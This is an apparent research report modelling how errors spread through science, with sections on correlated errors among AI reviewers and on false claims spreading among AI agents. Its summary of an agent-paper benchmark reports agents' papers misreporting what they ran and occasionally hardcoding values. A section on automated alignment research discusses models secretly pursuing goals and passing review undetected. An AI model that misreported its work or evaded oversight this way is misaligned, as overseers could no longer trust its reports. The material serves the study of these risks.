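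Notification itself also takes time. Müller and Koopmann (2016), in *The effect of delay on contact tracing*, model the delay between finding a patient and reaching the patient's contacts, who may go on infecting others in the meantime. Their approach to forward tracing can be adapted to the formula for R in research. Suppose that when someone finds a wrong result, a share α of its dependants are notified after a delay T, and that researchers stop building on a dependant once they hear. For a result that inherited its error, R then falls to

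R × [1 − α × A/(L + 2A) × e^(−T(1/A + 1/L))]

This adaptation is original and covers one step of notification, from a parent whose error someone found directly. The table applies it to the running example, where R is 0.60 and both A and L are 24 months.

| Delay before notification | R if all dependants are notified | R if half are notified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 6 months | 0.48 | 0.54 |
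| 12 months | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 24 months | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Even instant and complete notification lowers R by only a third. Half the time, someone finds the error in the dependant before anyone finds it in the parent, so the notice comes too late. In other cases, researchers have already built on the dependant by the time the notice arrives. A one-year delay removes almost two thirds of the remaining benefit.

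Fields that are slow to find errors benefit least from this kind of notification. If the mean validation lag is 120 months instead of 24, instantly notifying everyone lowers R only from 1.00 to 0.86, because most use of the affected results happens before anyone finds the error. Also notifying the dependants' own dependants would help more.

Tracing works better with variable delays than with fixed delays of the same mean. If the delays in sending notices were exponentially distributed with a mean of 12 months, so that some notices went out almost at once and others took years, R would be 0.50 instead of 0.53. Müller and Koopmann similarly found that backward tracing had a larger effect with exponential delays than with fixed ones. They also note that a latent period, when people are infected but not yet infectious, gives tracers time to reach them before they infect others. The counterpart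 in research is the time between a result's release and the first work that builds on it.

Okolie and Müller (2020), in *Exact and approximate formulas for contact tracing on random trees*, study contact tracing when each person has a limited set of contacts. In their equations for backward tracing, each person the source could infect provides a separate chance of tracing the source. This suggests that errors should be easier to catch in widely used results and tools, where they are most dangerous. If each dependant independently had a 10% chance of leading someone back to the fault, a source with four dependants would have a 34% chance of discovery, and one with 50 would have a 99.5% chance.

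Okolie and Müller also compare tracing that stops after one step with tracing that continues from every person it finds. When the chance of following a link is low, the two have nearly the same effect, because reaching someone two links away requires following both links. At a 10% chance per link, that happens only 1% of the time. Long chains of notices are therefore of little use until each link is likely to be followed.

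The analogy with epidemics is weakest on what happens after a trace. Barlow assumes that tracers can tell with certainty whether a contact is infected. An author notified that their paper depends on a faulty one still has to find out whether their own is wrong, which may mean redoing the work. In the chemistry case, four of the ten papers listed as affected relied on the faulty script for a main finding, but whether they were wrong depended on the operating system used, which the papers didn't state. A patient also has only one infector, whereas a result with three essential parents may have inherited errors from more than one, so it could still be wrong after its authors correct for one faulty parent.

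Contact tracers also have too few names, because patients forget contacts or never knew them, while anyone sending notices about faulty work has too many, because researchers publish long reference lists. Most of those notices will go to people whose results don't depend on the faulty work. If many notices are irrelevant, authors may start to ignore them, which lowers α in practice even when the list of recipients is complete. Lean's automatic dependency records avoid most of this problem.

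## Errors that authors and checkers both miss

An error has to be found before anyone can notify the people who built on it. The earlier models optimistically assume either that a check finds every error it reaches or that each new checker has a fresh chance of finding what the last one missed. If each checker independently misses 30% of errors, three checkers together miss 2.7%, and ten miss about six in a million. But ten copies of one AI model that all miss the same errors still miss 30%.

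### The limit on faster checking

Suppose that no available check can detect a share u of wrong results, and that checks find the rest with a mean lag of L. The survival share is then

s = u + (1 − u) × L/(A + L)

Faster checking shrinks the second term but not the first, so s can't fall below u, and ρ can't fall below mτu. Contamination therefore runs away, however fast the checks are, whenever

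mτu > 1

In the running example mτ is 1.2, so u would have to exceed 83%. If each result has three essential parents and every error carries over (τ = 1), mτ is 3 and u only has to exceed one third. The table uses a primary error rate of 5% and shows the best case, in which checks find every detectable error immediately. This extension, like the balance equation, is original to this report.

| Undetectable share u | ρ if mτ = 1.2 | c if mτ = 1.2 | ρ if mτ = 3 | c if mτ = 3 |
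|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 5.6% | 0.30 | 7.0% |
| 30% | 0.36 | 7.6% | 0.90 | 24% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 11.3% | 1.50 | 79% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 42% | 2.70 | 99.9% |

The threshold assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that a result built on an undetectable error is no harder to check than any other wrong result. Such a result contains no new mistake, so a checker who accepts the faulty parent may find nothing wrong. Strictly, u in the threshold should be the undetectable share among results that inherited an undetectable error. If that share is 100%, undetectable errors have an R of 1.2 in the running example, even if they are a tiny minority of all errors. They eventually contaminate 44% of results, though at first their number would double only about every seven years. In practice, failed predictions would expose some of them along the way.

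### AI checkers that err together

The correlation φ between two checkers' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. A standard formula from survey sampling converts it into the number of independent checkers that n similar ones are worth:

n/(1 + (n − 1)φ)

This never exceeds 1/φ, however many checkers there are. It measures how much information the average vote contains, not the share of errors that everyone misses, but both get worse as φ rises.

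In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more like them could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine were worth only 2.7 independent models.

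Better AI models still seem to make many of the same errors as each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Three such judges provide only as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. As AI improves, it could therefore make fewer errors while other AI models miss a larger share of them.

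Models can also be worse at catching their own errors than other models' errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced them. They were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even after the study adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were. The pattern is less consistent in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), only one of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was worst at spotting errors in its own solutions. All three spotted a weaker model's errors more easily than stronger models' errors.

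### Two sources with the same error

In the running example, giving every need a second independent source cut contamination from 11.3% to 5.03%. But if the sources' errors have a correlation of φ, and each source passes on an error with probability x = τsc, both do so with probability

x² + φx(1 − x)

When x is small, the second term dominates. Having two sources for every need then protects only as well as having one source for a share φ of needs and sources that cannot fail for the rest, so contamination runs away when φmτs > 1. With φ = 0.5, contamination in the running example is 7.0%. If nobody checks anything, it is 12%, compared with 5.1% for independent sources. If mτ is 3 and nobody checks, any correlation φ above one third makes contamination run away, even though every need has two sources.

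Similar sources are also less likely to reveal an error by contradicting each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote could not show which one. This is why Jeannot calls replication by AI systems with a shared architecture an "echo" of the original result.

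### What AI reviewers miss in papers with planted errors

The most direct way to find out which errors checkers miss is to plant known ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and all systems together caught 93.

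Pooling the systems helps, but less than it would if they missed errors independently. Multiplying the eleven systems' miss rates gives each error a 1 in 6,500 chance of being missed by all of them, so even one such error would have been surprising, but there were seven. This doesn't prove that shared training is the cause, because some errors are harder to find than others. Running the same general-purpose model three times found no new errors.

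All seven missed errors were omissions, meaning Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. One deletion included the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the successful ones, but no system flagged this.

The 7% figure is not an estimate of u, because Litvak made the errors harder after models caught nearly all of the first set, and nobody knows how the final mix compares with the errors in real papers. The benchmark also didn't measure false positives. The eleven systems made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, including duplicates, and someone would have to sort through them all to find the 93 catches. An editor who relied on the best system alone would miss 29% of the errors.

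Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, got similar results for 24 papers from eight fields. The best system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%. The researchers checked 40 of the planted errors by hand and judged only 33 to be clearly valid, so some of the 17% that every model missed may not be errors. But a language model generated the errors, so they may be of a kind that such models notice easily.

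Both benchmarks use mistakes planted in a paper's own text, so they are little help in measuring how often inherited errors are caught, since those may not be visible in the text. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer to measuring this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. Some of the 357 errors they planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers misreported what a cited work had found. In astrophysics, the best system caught 46.7% of these, and no other caught more than 26.7%. But catching such an error only requires checking whether the paper describes its source correctly, not whether the source is right.

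The share of errors that are undetectable also depends on what checkers can see. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which auditors looked for hidden methodological failures in AI-generated research. Their accuracy was 53.7%, barely better than guessing, when they had only the manuscript, and 81.5% when they also had records of the work behind it.

### How much reviewers overlap

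Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied real reviews instead of planted errors. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers also paired each criticism with every criticism by other reviewers of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0% of pairs, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. (The more detailed analysis gives 20.9% and 3.4%.)

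Part of this gap exists because the AI reviews were shorter. The AI reviewers could make at most five points per paper and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8, and two short lists of major problems will have more in common than two long ones. Allowing for length reduces the difference from sevenfold to threefold, with a typical AI criticism having about 0.9 matches in another AI's review and a typical human criticism having about 0.3 in another human's.

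Agreement between reviewers is harmless when they are right, but it makes a second AI reviewer less useful. One AI reviewer made 27% of the points that a human reviewer had made. Three independent AI reviewers would together have made about 61%, but the actual three made 46%.

### Automated alignment research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that correlated, hard-to-spot errors are especially dangerous in alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. They worry that this evidence could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

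Much of the work consists of what Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. An example is judging what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. When human judgment on such a task is systematically flawed, training agents to satisfy human reviewers removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose 10% of an agent's results are wrong and reviewers can detect half of these errors. If training removes nine tenths of the detectable errors, the error rate that reviewers measure falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the true rate falls only from 10% to 5.5%. The share of errors that reviewers can't detect rises from 50% to 91%. The number of these errors hasn't changed, but the research now looks much more reliable than it is. Bowkis and colleagues suspect that training could also make errors harder to spot.

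They give several other reasons why reviewers may struggle. Agents may make different kinds of mistakes than people do, or use arguments that people can't follow. Agents' errors are also correlated, because agents share training data and often weights. And agents may produce so much research that reviewers can't see how it is connected.

Combining studies can lead to a wrong conclusion even if each one is sound on its own terms. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. If each paper had a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and the papers were independent, all ten would do so about six times in a million. But if they all rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all clear the model if that assumption were false, the chance that all ten wrongly clear a dangerous model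 is at least 5%.

In most fields, later work would eventually expose the false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because developers might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A short validation lag is little help if the first use of a wrong result does irreversible damage.

The argument is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues cite only errors that people caught in current AI work, such as false proofs and attempts to cheat on coding tests. These examples show that AI research contains errors, but not how many remain hidden.

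### Different checkers and objective tests

One way to reduce shared errors is to use checkers that differ more from each other. Choosing models from different companies isn't enough, since in Kohli's study each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Differences in capability helped more in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models made more mistakes, and on one of two datasets the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of three leading models alone.

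People and AI models may complement each other better. Kim and colleagues found that human and AI reviewers made the same point in only 5.1% of pairs. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no human counterpart, and scientists judged 82% of those correct. Even a second copy of the same model can help if it works differently. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the benefit to focusing on particular claims, comparing several attempts and looking for outside evidence.

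Objective tests are a stronger safeguard, because a checker can run a calculation without first noticing that the answer looks wrong. In the astrophysics papers of Zubeldia and colleagues, Claude caught 79% of planted numerical errors by reading and 91% when it could run code. The system that did best on misreported citations was required to retrieve and read the cited papers. Claude Code, a coding agent, could have retrieved them too but never did, so making a test available doesn't ensure that it happens. Tests can also be wrong, or test the wrong thing. In the machine-learning papers, two thirds of the mathematical errors that leading systems reported in unaltered copies were false alarms.

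Another reply is that human researchers share blind spots too. Jeannot describes errors in human research as largely uncorrelated, which overstates their independence. Kohli's figures for people imply correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for models on the same questions. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. Correlated errors therefore seem to be a problem in human research too, but a worse one with AI models.

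Whole fields have shared errors for decades. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. More reviewers with the same training would probably have accepted it too. Physicists abandoned the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. An error is undetectable only to the checks available at the time, so a new kind of test can lower u even when repeating the existing checks can't.

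## Measured error rates, dependence and delay

Researchers have measured quantities close to each of the models' inputs, but in different fields and usually for other purposes. How useful each estimate is depends on how closely the measured quantity matches the input.

### Primary errors in published papers

Counts of failed replications measure c, not ε, because they include inherited errors. Checking papers for mistakes of their own comes closer to measuring ε. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or calculations, in 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences (ICLR and NeurIPS) and a journal (TMLR). A second pass removed false alarms and marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader.

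The checker flagged something in 99.2% of papers, but most of what it flagged was minor. The share with at least one potentially substantive mistake was 23.8% for ICLR, 30.8% for NeurIPS and 36.0% for TMLR. The average NeurIPS paper had 3.8 flagged mistakes in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain the rise, since it also appeared when the checker read only the first ten pages.

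Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes the checker flagged, or 83.2%. The checker had marked 76 of the confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the reviewers agreed on 62 of those. The checker found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers planted in their own papers.

These shares could overestimate or underestimate ε. "Substantive" errors include some that would mislead readers but need not affect the findings, such as one paper's report that a dataset had 30 million pairs instead of 0.3 million. But a checker given only the text will miss most buggy code, bad data and flukes. The average share across all 2,500 papers is 27%. If that were the true ε, 45% of results in the running example would be contaminated, compared with 11% at the 5% error rate used so far.

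Retraction rates are much lower. Shuai, Moulinier and colleagues (2016), in *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact*, found 2,659 retracted articles in a database covering 1980 to 2014. The rate was 2.1 per 10,000 articles in molecular biology and genetics but only 0.17 per 10,000 in computer science. The share of AI papers with a potentially substantive mistake is more than 10,000 times the computer science retraction rate. Either most of those mistakes matter little or they rarely lead to retraction, and probably both are true. Retraction counts also include papers whose findings may be correct, since more than a quarter of the cases involved plagiarism.

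### Errors in papers by AI agents

AI agents leave code and result files, so researchers can compare what an agent wrote with what it did. In the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, then checked these follow-ups against the agents' files, and 21 of the 135 passed its integrity check.

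*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these failures and found that most were mismatches between what the paper reported and what the agent had done. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repeats when the agent had run nine. Signs of overt cheating, such as values written directly into the code, were rare.

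The researchers also traced individual numbers by hand in 18 of the papers. Of 211 numbers reported as results, 158 came from the right place, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six appeared nowhere in the files. Typical misattributions were reporting a standard deviation as a mean or crediting a baseline's score to the new method. After allowing for how they drew their sample, the researchers estimated that roughly a quarter to a third of the numbers lacked proper support. An automated test that simply searched the files for the reported value accepted 87–95% of these unsupported numbers.

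The rate depends heavily on the agent. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was grading its own work, which is a reason for caution. Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers and was more lenient, passing 12 of them where the original judge had passed six, but it ranked the groups of agents in the same order.

The benchmark doesn't give a value of ε for agents, though it may suggest that ε is high. Some papers that failed may be right, because running nine repeats instead of ten will seldom overturn a conclusion. A paper can also report every number faithfully and still be wrong because the experiment was badly designed.

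### References that do not exist

Invented references are easy to count, and each is good evidence that a paper's authors didn't check that source. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the study behind the earlier figure on preprint moderation, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It compared the share that matched no known publication with the share before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of peer-reviewed papers and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for social-science preprints. It estimates that the four collections it covered gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. Journals do little to remove them. In a set of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

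Other audits count affected papers:

- In biomedicine, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, which found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026.
- In computational linguistics, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found about 300 affected papers among 17,842 from 2024 and 2025, or 1.7%.
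- In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference and 17 in those of 2026.

These rates are lower bounds on how many papers contain unchecked material, because most unchecked references will still be real. An invented reference in an introduction may have no bearing on the paper's result, so the rates are not lower bounds on ε. The trend is more informative than the level. In the *Lancet* audit, the rate rose tenfold in about three years.

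### How many earlier results a paper needs

*Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) reproduces a scheme that Chubin and Moitra published in 1975 for classifying citations by purpose. A citation is "essential" if the findings depend on it or if it supplies a tool, method or mathematical result that the research needed. The other categories are supporting observations, mentions without comment, and criticism. Only essential citations correspond to m.

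Estimates of the share of citations that are essential vary widely. *Should Citations be Counted Separately from Each Originating Section* (2019) mentions a study of cardiology and diabetes research in which only 1% of citations were essential, and one of structural engineering in which a quarter were important for understanding the new work. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) describes six humanities and social-science fields in which fewer than half of citations were perfunctory, which leaves more than half as essential. At these shares, a paper with 35 references, the average that Golosovsky and Solomon found in physics, would have anywhere from 0.35 to more than 17 essential parents.

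Much of the disagreement is about what "essential" means. A historian may need a certain theorist's concept to write an essay, but a concept isn't a finding that could turn out to be false.

In *The backbone of science*, Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify the sources of about 66,000 papers in five fields, meaning the references without which a paper would not have been possible. The model selected 16–27% of references. But when they asked it separately for "significant" and "inspirational" references, the two lists typically shared only about half their entries or fewer. The model selected an average of one source per paper or fewer, but this count is too low because the data include only the one to five references per paper that were to other papers in the same collection. At the same percentages, a paper with 35 references would have roughly six to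 nine sources.

The same researchers also found that in quantum computing and gravitational-wave research, the number of sources per paper grew much more slowly than the number of references. Longer reference lists are therefore weak evidence that papers depend on more previous work.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, followed 1,330 randomised trials that journals later retracted. Other publications cited these trials 82,398 times, but only 847 systematic reviews pooled their data, or about one review per 100 citations. The number of publications that depended on the trials could be higher, because research can rely on a trial without pooling its data.

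Formal mathematics has exact dependency counts, but for declarations rather than papers. The totals that Li and colleagues extracted give an average of 27 dependencies per declaration in Lean's main library, or about seven without those that Lean inserts automatically. The longest chain of dependencies has 84 links. *TheoremGraph* (2026) also reports an average of about seven for smaller Lean libraries, not counting dependencies on the main library. These numbers can't be applied to papers because a declaration can be a one-line definition.

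### How often a wrong parent spoils the result

The transmission probability τ is the least well measured of the inputs. Research on retracted trials comes closest to measuring it. Xu and colleagues recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses, which combine data from several trials, after leaving out the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them, statistical significance in 16.0%, and both in 3.9%, so about 20% changed in at least one of these ways. A smaller study by Graña Possamai and colleagues had a similar result, with significance changing in 18 of 173 meta-analyses, according to Primary Care Notebook's *Retracted studies*.

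τ is probably much higher for a result with only one source, because a meta-analysis also includes other trials. Meta-analyses of ten trials had 2.6 times the odds of changing direction of those with 20 or more. Some of the changes may also not be due to errors, because removing any trial leaves less data, and a result can lose significance even if the trial was sound.

The same study gives a rough value of R for one route by which errors spread. Retracted trials seriously distorted the conclusions of 68 reviews, or about 0.05 reviews per trial. This figure omits reviews not in English, reviews whose calculations the researchers couldn't reproduce, and every other kind of later work, but the undercount would have to be very large to bring R near 1. The ratio is higher at the next step. The 68 reviews were used in 157 guideline documents, or about 2.3 per review, although a guideline can cite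 a distorted review and still give sound advice.

One could try to estimate τ on a larger scale by checking whether papers that cite retracted work are more likely to be wrong. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* used the closest available proxy for error, later retraction, in 10.5 million biomedical papers. It used only links and retractions known by January 2024 to predict retractions up to October 2026. Papers that cited retracted work were 8.8 times as likely to be retracted later. Comparing papers from the same journal and year reduced this to the threefold difference described earlier.

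The remainder may have causes other than inherited error. Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers, often produce articles that cite each other. Of 416 paper-mill articles that journals retracted in 2022, about 42% cited or were cited by another retracted paper. Such articles are wrong because they have the same origin, so correcting one would not correct the others. Shared authors create a similar problem, because researchers cite themselves and someone who fabricated one dataset may have fabricated another. Comparing papers within a journal doesn't adjust for that.

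The size of the effect doesn't determine τ either. Having one retracted reference was associated with a rise in the chance of later retraction from 0.035% to 0.27%, or about 0.24 percentage points. That increase is consistent with a τ of 0.4 if one citation in ten is essential and journals retract 6% of the papers that inherit an error. It is also consistent with a τ of zero if paper mills and repeat offenders explain the whole increase.

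Citation counts are even less direct. Shuai and colleagues found that retracted papers lost citations but the penalty did not seem to spread to papers that had cited them. In contrast, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* that the median paper citing retracted work received 19% fewer citations than expected in its fourth year, and the median paper six steps away received 47% fewer. They interpret this shortfall as harm that grows with distance.

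Inherited error should produce the opposite pattern, since each extra step gives an error another chance to die out. A possible explanation is that a few papers in any journal attract most of the citations, so if "expected" means the average, a typical paper falls short of it even with no link to retracted work. Either way, losing citations is not a reliable sign that a paper is wrong, nor is keeping them a sign that it is right.

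### How long errors last and how old parents are

Most data on the validation lag come from retraction dates. The median time from publication to retraction was two years for the articles that Shuai and colleagues studied, 21 months for the trials, and about 2.7 years for biomedical papers retracted since January 2024.

The models need the mean time to retraction, which is longer than the median of 21 months. If journals retracted bad trials at a constant rate, that median would imply a mean of 31 months, and a quarter of retractions would take more than 43 months. A quarter actually took more than 90 months, so the mean is probably well above 31.

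More seriously, these figures include only errors that somebody caught. If just 1% of computer-science papers had a fatal mistake, then at the retraction rate above, journals would have retracted fewer than one in 500 of those papers. If the rest stayed undetected, the survival share s would be almost 1, however quickly the few retractions came. Researchers also learn about errors from published corrections and from colleagues who couldn't get a method to work, so s is probably lower, but nobody records how often this happens. For retracted papers, the dates overstate the lag somewhat, because journals usually investigate after someone has found the problem.

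Encouragingly, the errors that are found seem to be in work that people use. Retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as comparable papers in the five years before retraction.

Inherited errors probably last longer than primary ones. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of affected systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Huang and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers wrote to authors whose articles, 88 in all, cited retracted papers. Half replied, and 11 took corrective action. Some of the others may have had nothing to correct, but the result is not a good sign for schemes that rely on notifying authors.

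There is less evidence on parent age. Reference lists give the age of every cited work, but the essential parents may be older or younger than the rest. *In-depth Research Impact Summarization through Fine-Grained Temporal Citation Analysis* (2025) suggests that computer scientists make real use of a paper early and later cite it mostly as background, which would make essential parents younger than average. But the network-science papers that the language model most often chose as sources date from 1999 to 2010, in a collection that runs to 2022, so a few standard works stay in use for decades. Neither finding gives a mean age, so any value of A is an assumption.

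### What the estimates allow

The table gives a plausible range for each quantity. The ranges are judgments informed by the studies above, not confidence intervals.

| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary error rate (ε) | 1% | 30% | Low end assumed, high end from the audit of AI papers |
| Essential parents (m) | 0.35 | 9 | 1% to 25% of 35 references |
| Transmission probability (τ) | 0.05 | 0.5 | Low end from meta-analyses, high end assumed |
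| Validation lag (L) | 2.6 years | Never found | Retraction dates, and the scarcity of retractions |
| Parent age (A) | 2 years | 10 years | Assumed |
| Survival share (s) | 0.2 | 1 | L/(A + L) |
| Open links per result (ρ) | 0.004 | 4.5 | m × τ × s |

The highest ρ is more than 1,000 times the lowest, and the threshold for runaway contamination lies between them. If m, τ and s vary independently and every value in each range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the median ρ is 0.13 and about 5% of combinations exceed the threshold of 1. Raising the upper limit of τ from 0.5 to 1 increases that share to 11%. The running example's ρ of 0.6 is towards the high end, so it is fairly pessimistic for the published record as a whole. Because ρ doesn't depend on ε, the high error rates in AI agents' papers are not evidence that contamination runs away, though they do raise the contaminated share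 whether ρ is above or below the threshold.

The highest values of m and τ are also unlikely to occur together, as are the lowest. A loose definition of "essential" gives a paper many parents, most of which could be wrong without much consequence, while a strict one gives it a few that matter a lot. It would be better to measure mτ directly by asking experts how many references in each of a sample of papers would overturn the main result if they were false. That would probably narrow the range of ρ more than better data on lags would.

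Formal mathematics is the only field where ρ is clearly below 1 on these data, and only for errors of logic. With 27 dependencies per declaration, all of which transmit errors, ρ stays below 1 as long as fewer than 3.7% of faults are still undetected when someone builds on them. Lean's checks should keep the share of undetected logic errors close to zero. Nobody has measured the share for definitions that don't mean what mathematicians think they mean, and it could easily exceed 3.7%.

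Clinical trials are a partial second case. Errors pass from trials to reviews and from reviews to guidelines, but each new trial collects its own data, so pooled data alone can't carry an error back into new trials and keep it spreading. In the rest of empirical science, and in AI research in particular, the estimates are compatible with a ρ well below 1 or well above it.

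## Experiments on false claims spreading among AI agents

Measuring how far errors have spread through the published record requires knowing which results are wrong. In experiments with groups of AI agents, researchers can give one agent a claim they know to be false and count how many others adopt it. These experiments come closer to measuring the transmission probability τ directly than any data on published papers, though a few agents exchanging messages for a few minutes are very different from a scientific field.

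### The eigenvalue threshold

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu et al., 2026) tested six widely used frameworks for coordinating AI agents, with three or four agents in each. The false claim was an outdated notice that a data source had moved, and the researchers set up the experiment so that the first agent would accept it. By the end, every agent had adopted the claim in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% had in the sixth. The teams included agents whose job was to review the others' work.

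How far a false claim spread depended heavily on which agent it started with. In two of the frameworks, a coordinator passes messages between the other agents. A claim that started with the coordinator reached every agent, but one that started with another agent reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also found that claims spread most in networks with a few dominant hubs.

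How the agents received the claim also mattered. In a separate test, a false claim stated plainly in an ordinary message seldom reached a team's final output, although it did in 47% of runs in one setting. The 100% figures are therefore not typical values of τ.

To explain the spread, Xie and colleagues model adoption round by round. An agent that holds the claim persuades each agent that reads its messages with probability β per round, and drops the claim with probability δ. While few agents hold the claim, their number grows if

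β × λ > δ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table recording who reads whom. It is roughly the effective number of readers per agent when a claim circulates for many rounds. If every agent reads four others and has four readers, λ is 4. In a star with a coordinator and four workers, λ is 2, because the claim alternates between an agent with four readers and agents with one. The condition means that agents holding the claim win converts faster than they change their minds, much like the branching threshold of R = 1.

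The researchers fitted the model to experiments in which five agents could pass on a meaningless codeword for five rounds, with 20 runs per network. The table compares the threshold with the experimental results.

| Network | λ | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Growth expected? | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | Yes | 98% |
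| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | No | 92% |

The threshold fails for the chain. Its λ is zero because no message ever returns to an earlier agent, so nothing can circulate, but the codeword still travelled down the chain and reached almost everyone. The same problem affects any network without loops, including a dependency graph, whose arrows always run from earlier to later results. (The eigenvalue condition for specialties avoids it by grouping results into fields, since two fields can each build on the other's work.)

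The fitted curves were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed ones, but this is a weak test because the researchers chose β and δ to match those same curves. Repeating a codeword is also different from relying on a false claim. When the researchers fitted the model to realistic false claims, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

The threshold was also a poor guide to whether a defence had worked. Xie and colleagues built software that splits messages into individual claims, compares them with confirmed ones and sends contradicted claims back to the agents that made them. In two frameworks it reduced final adoption from 76–80% to 4–18%. All of these cases were still above the threshold, because the fitted δ was zero with the defence on, and when δ is zero any positive β is above the threshold. Adoption fell because β dropped so far that the claim had little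 time to spread. The researchers call the threshold a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

The most useful finding for research may be that detecting a false claim does little good if others keep using it. When the software could still detect false claims but no longer block them, only 3.1% of runs avoided the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

### Predicting spread from each agent's response

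Yu, Lu and colleagues (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026) use a method that also works for networks without loops. They run the same task with and without an inserted error and measure how strongly each agent's output responds to a change in its input. They then multiply these responses along each path to the final answer and add up the products. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, they treat each turn as a separate point in the network, which removes the loops.

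They tested the method with three models from the Qwen family in six kinds of workflow. The predicted ranking of how strongly errors would affect the final output correlated at 0.84 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. The method predicts how much the content changes, not whether the answer is wrong. Still, it seems a better starting point for research than an eigenvalue, because it amounts to estimating something like τ for each link.

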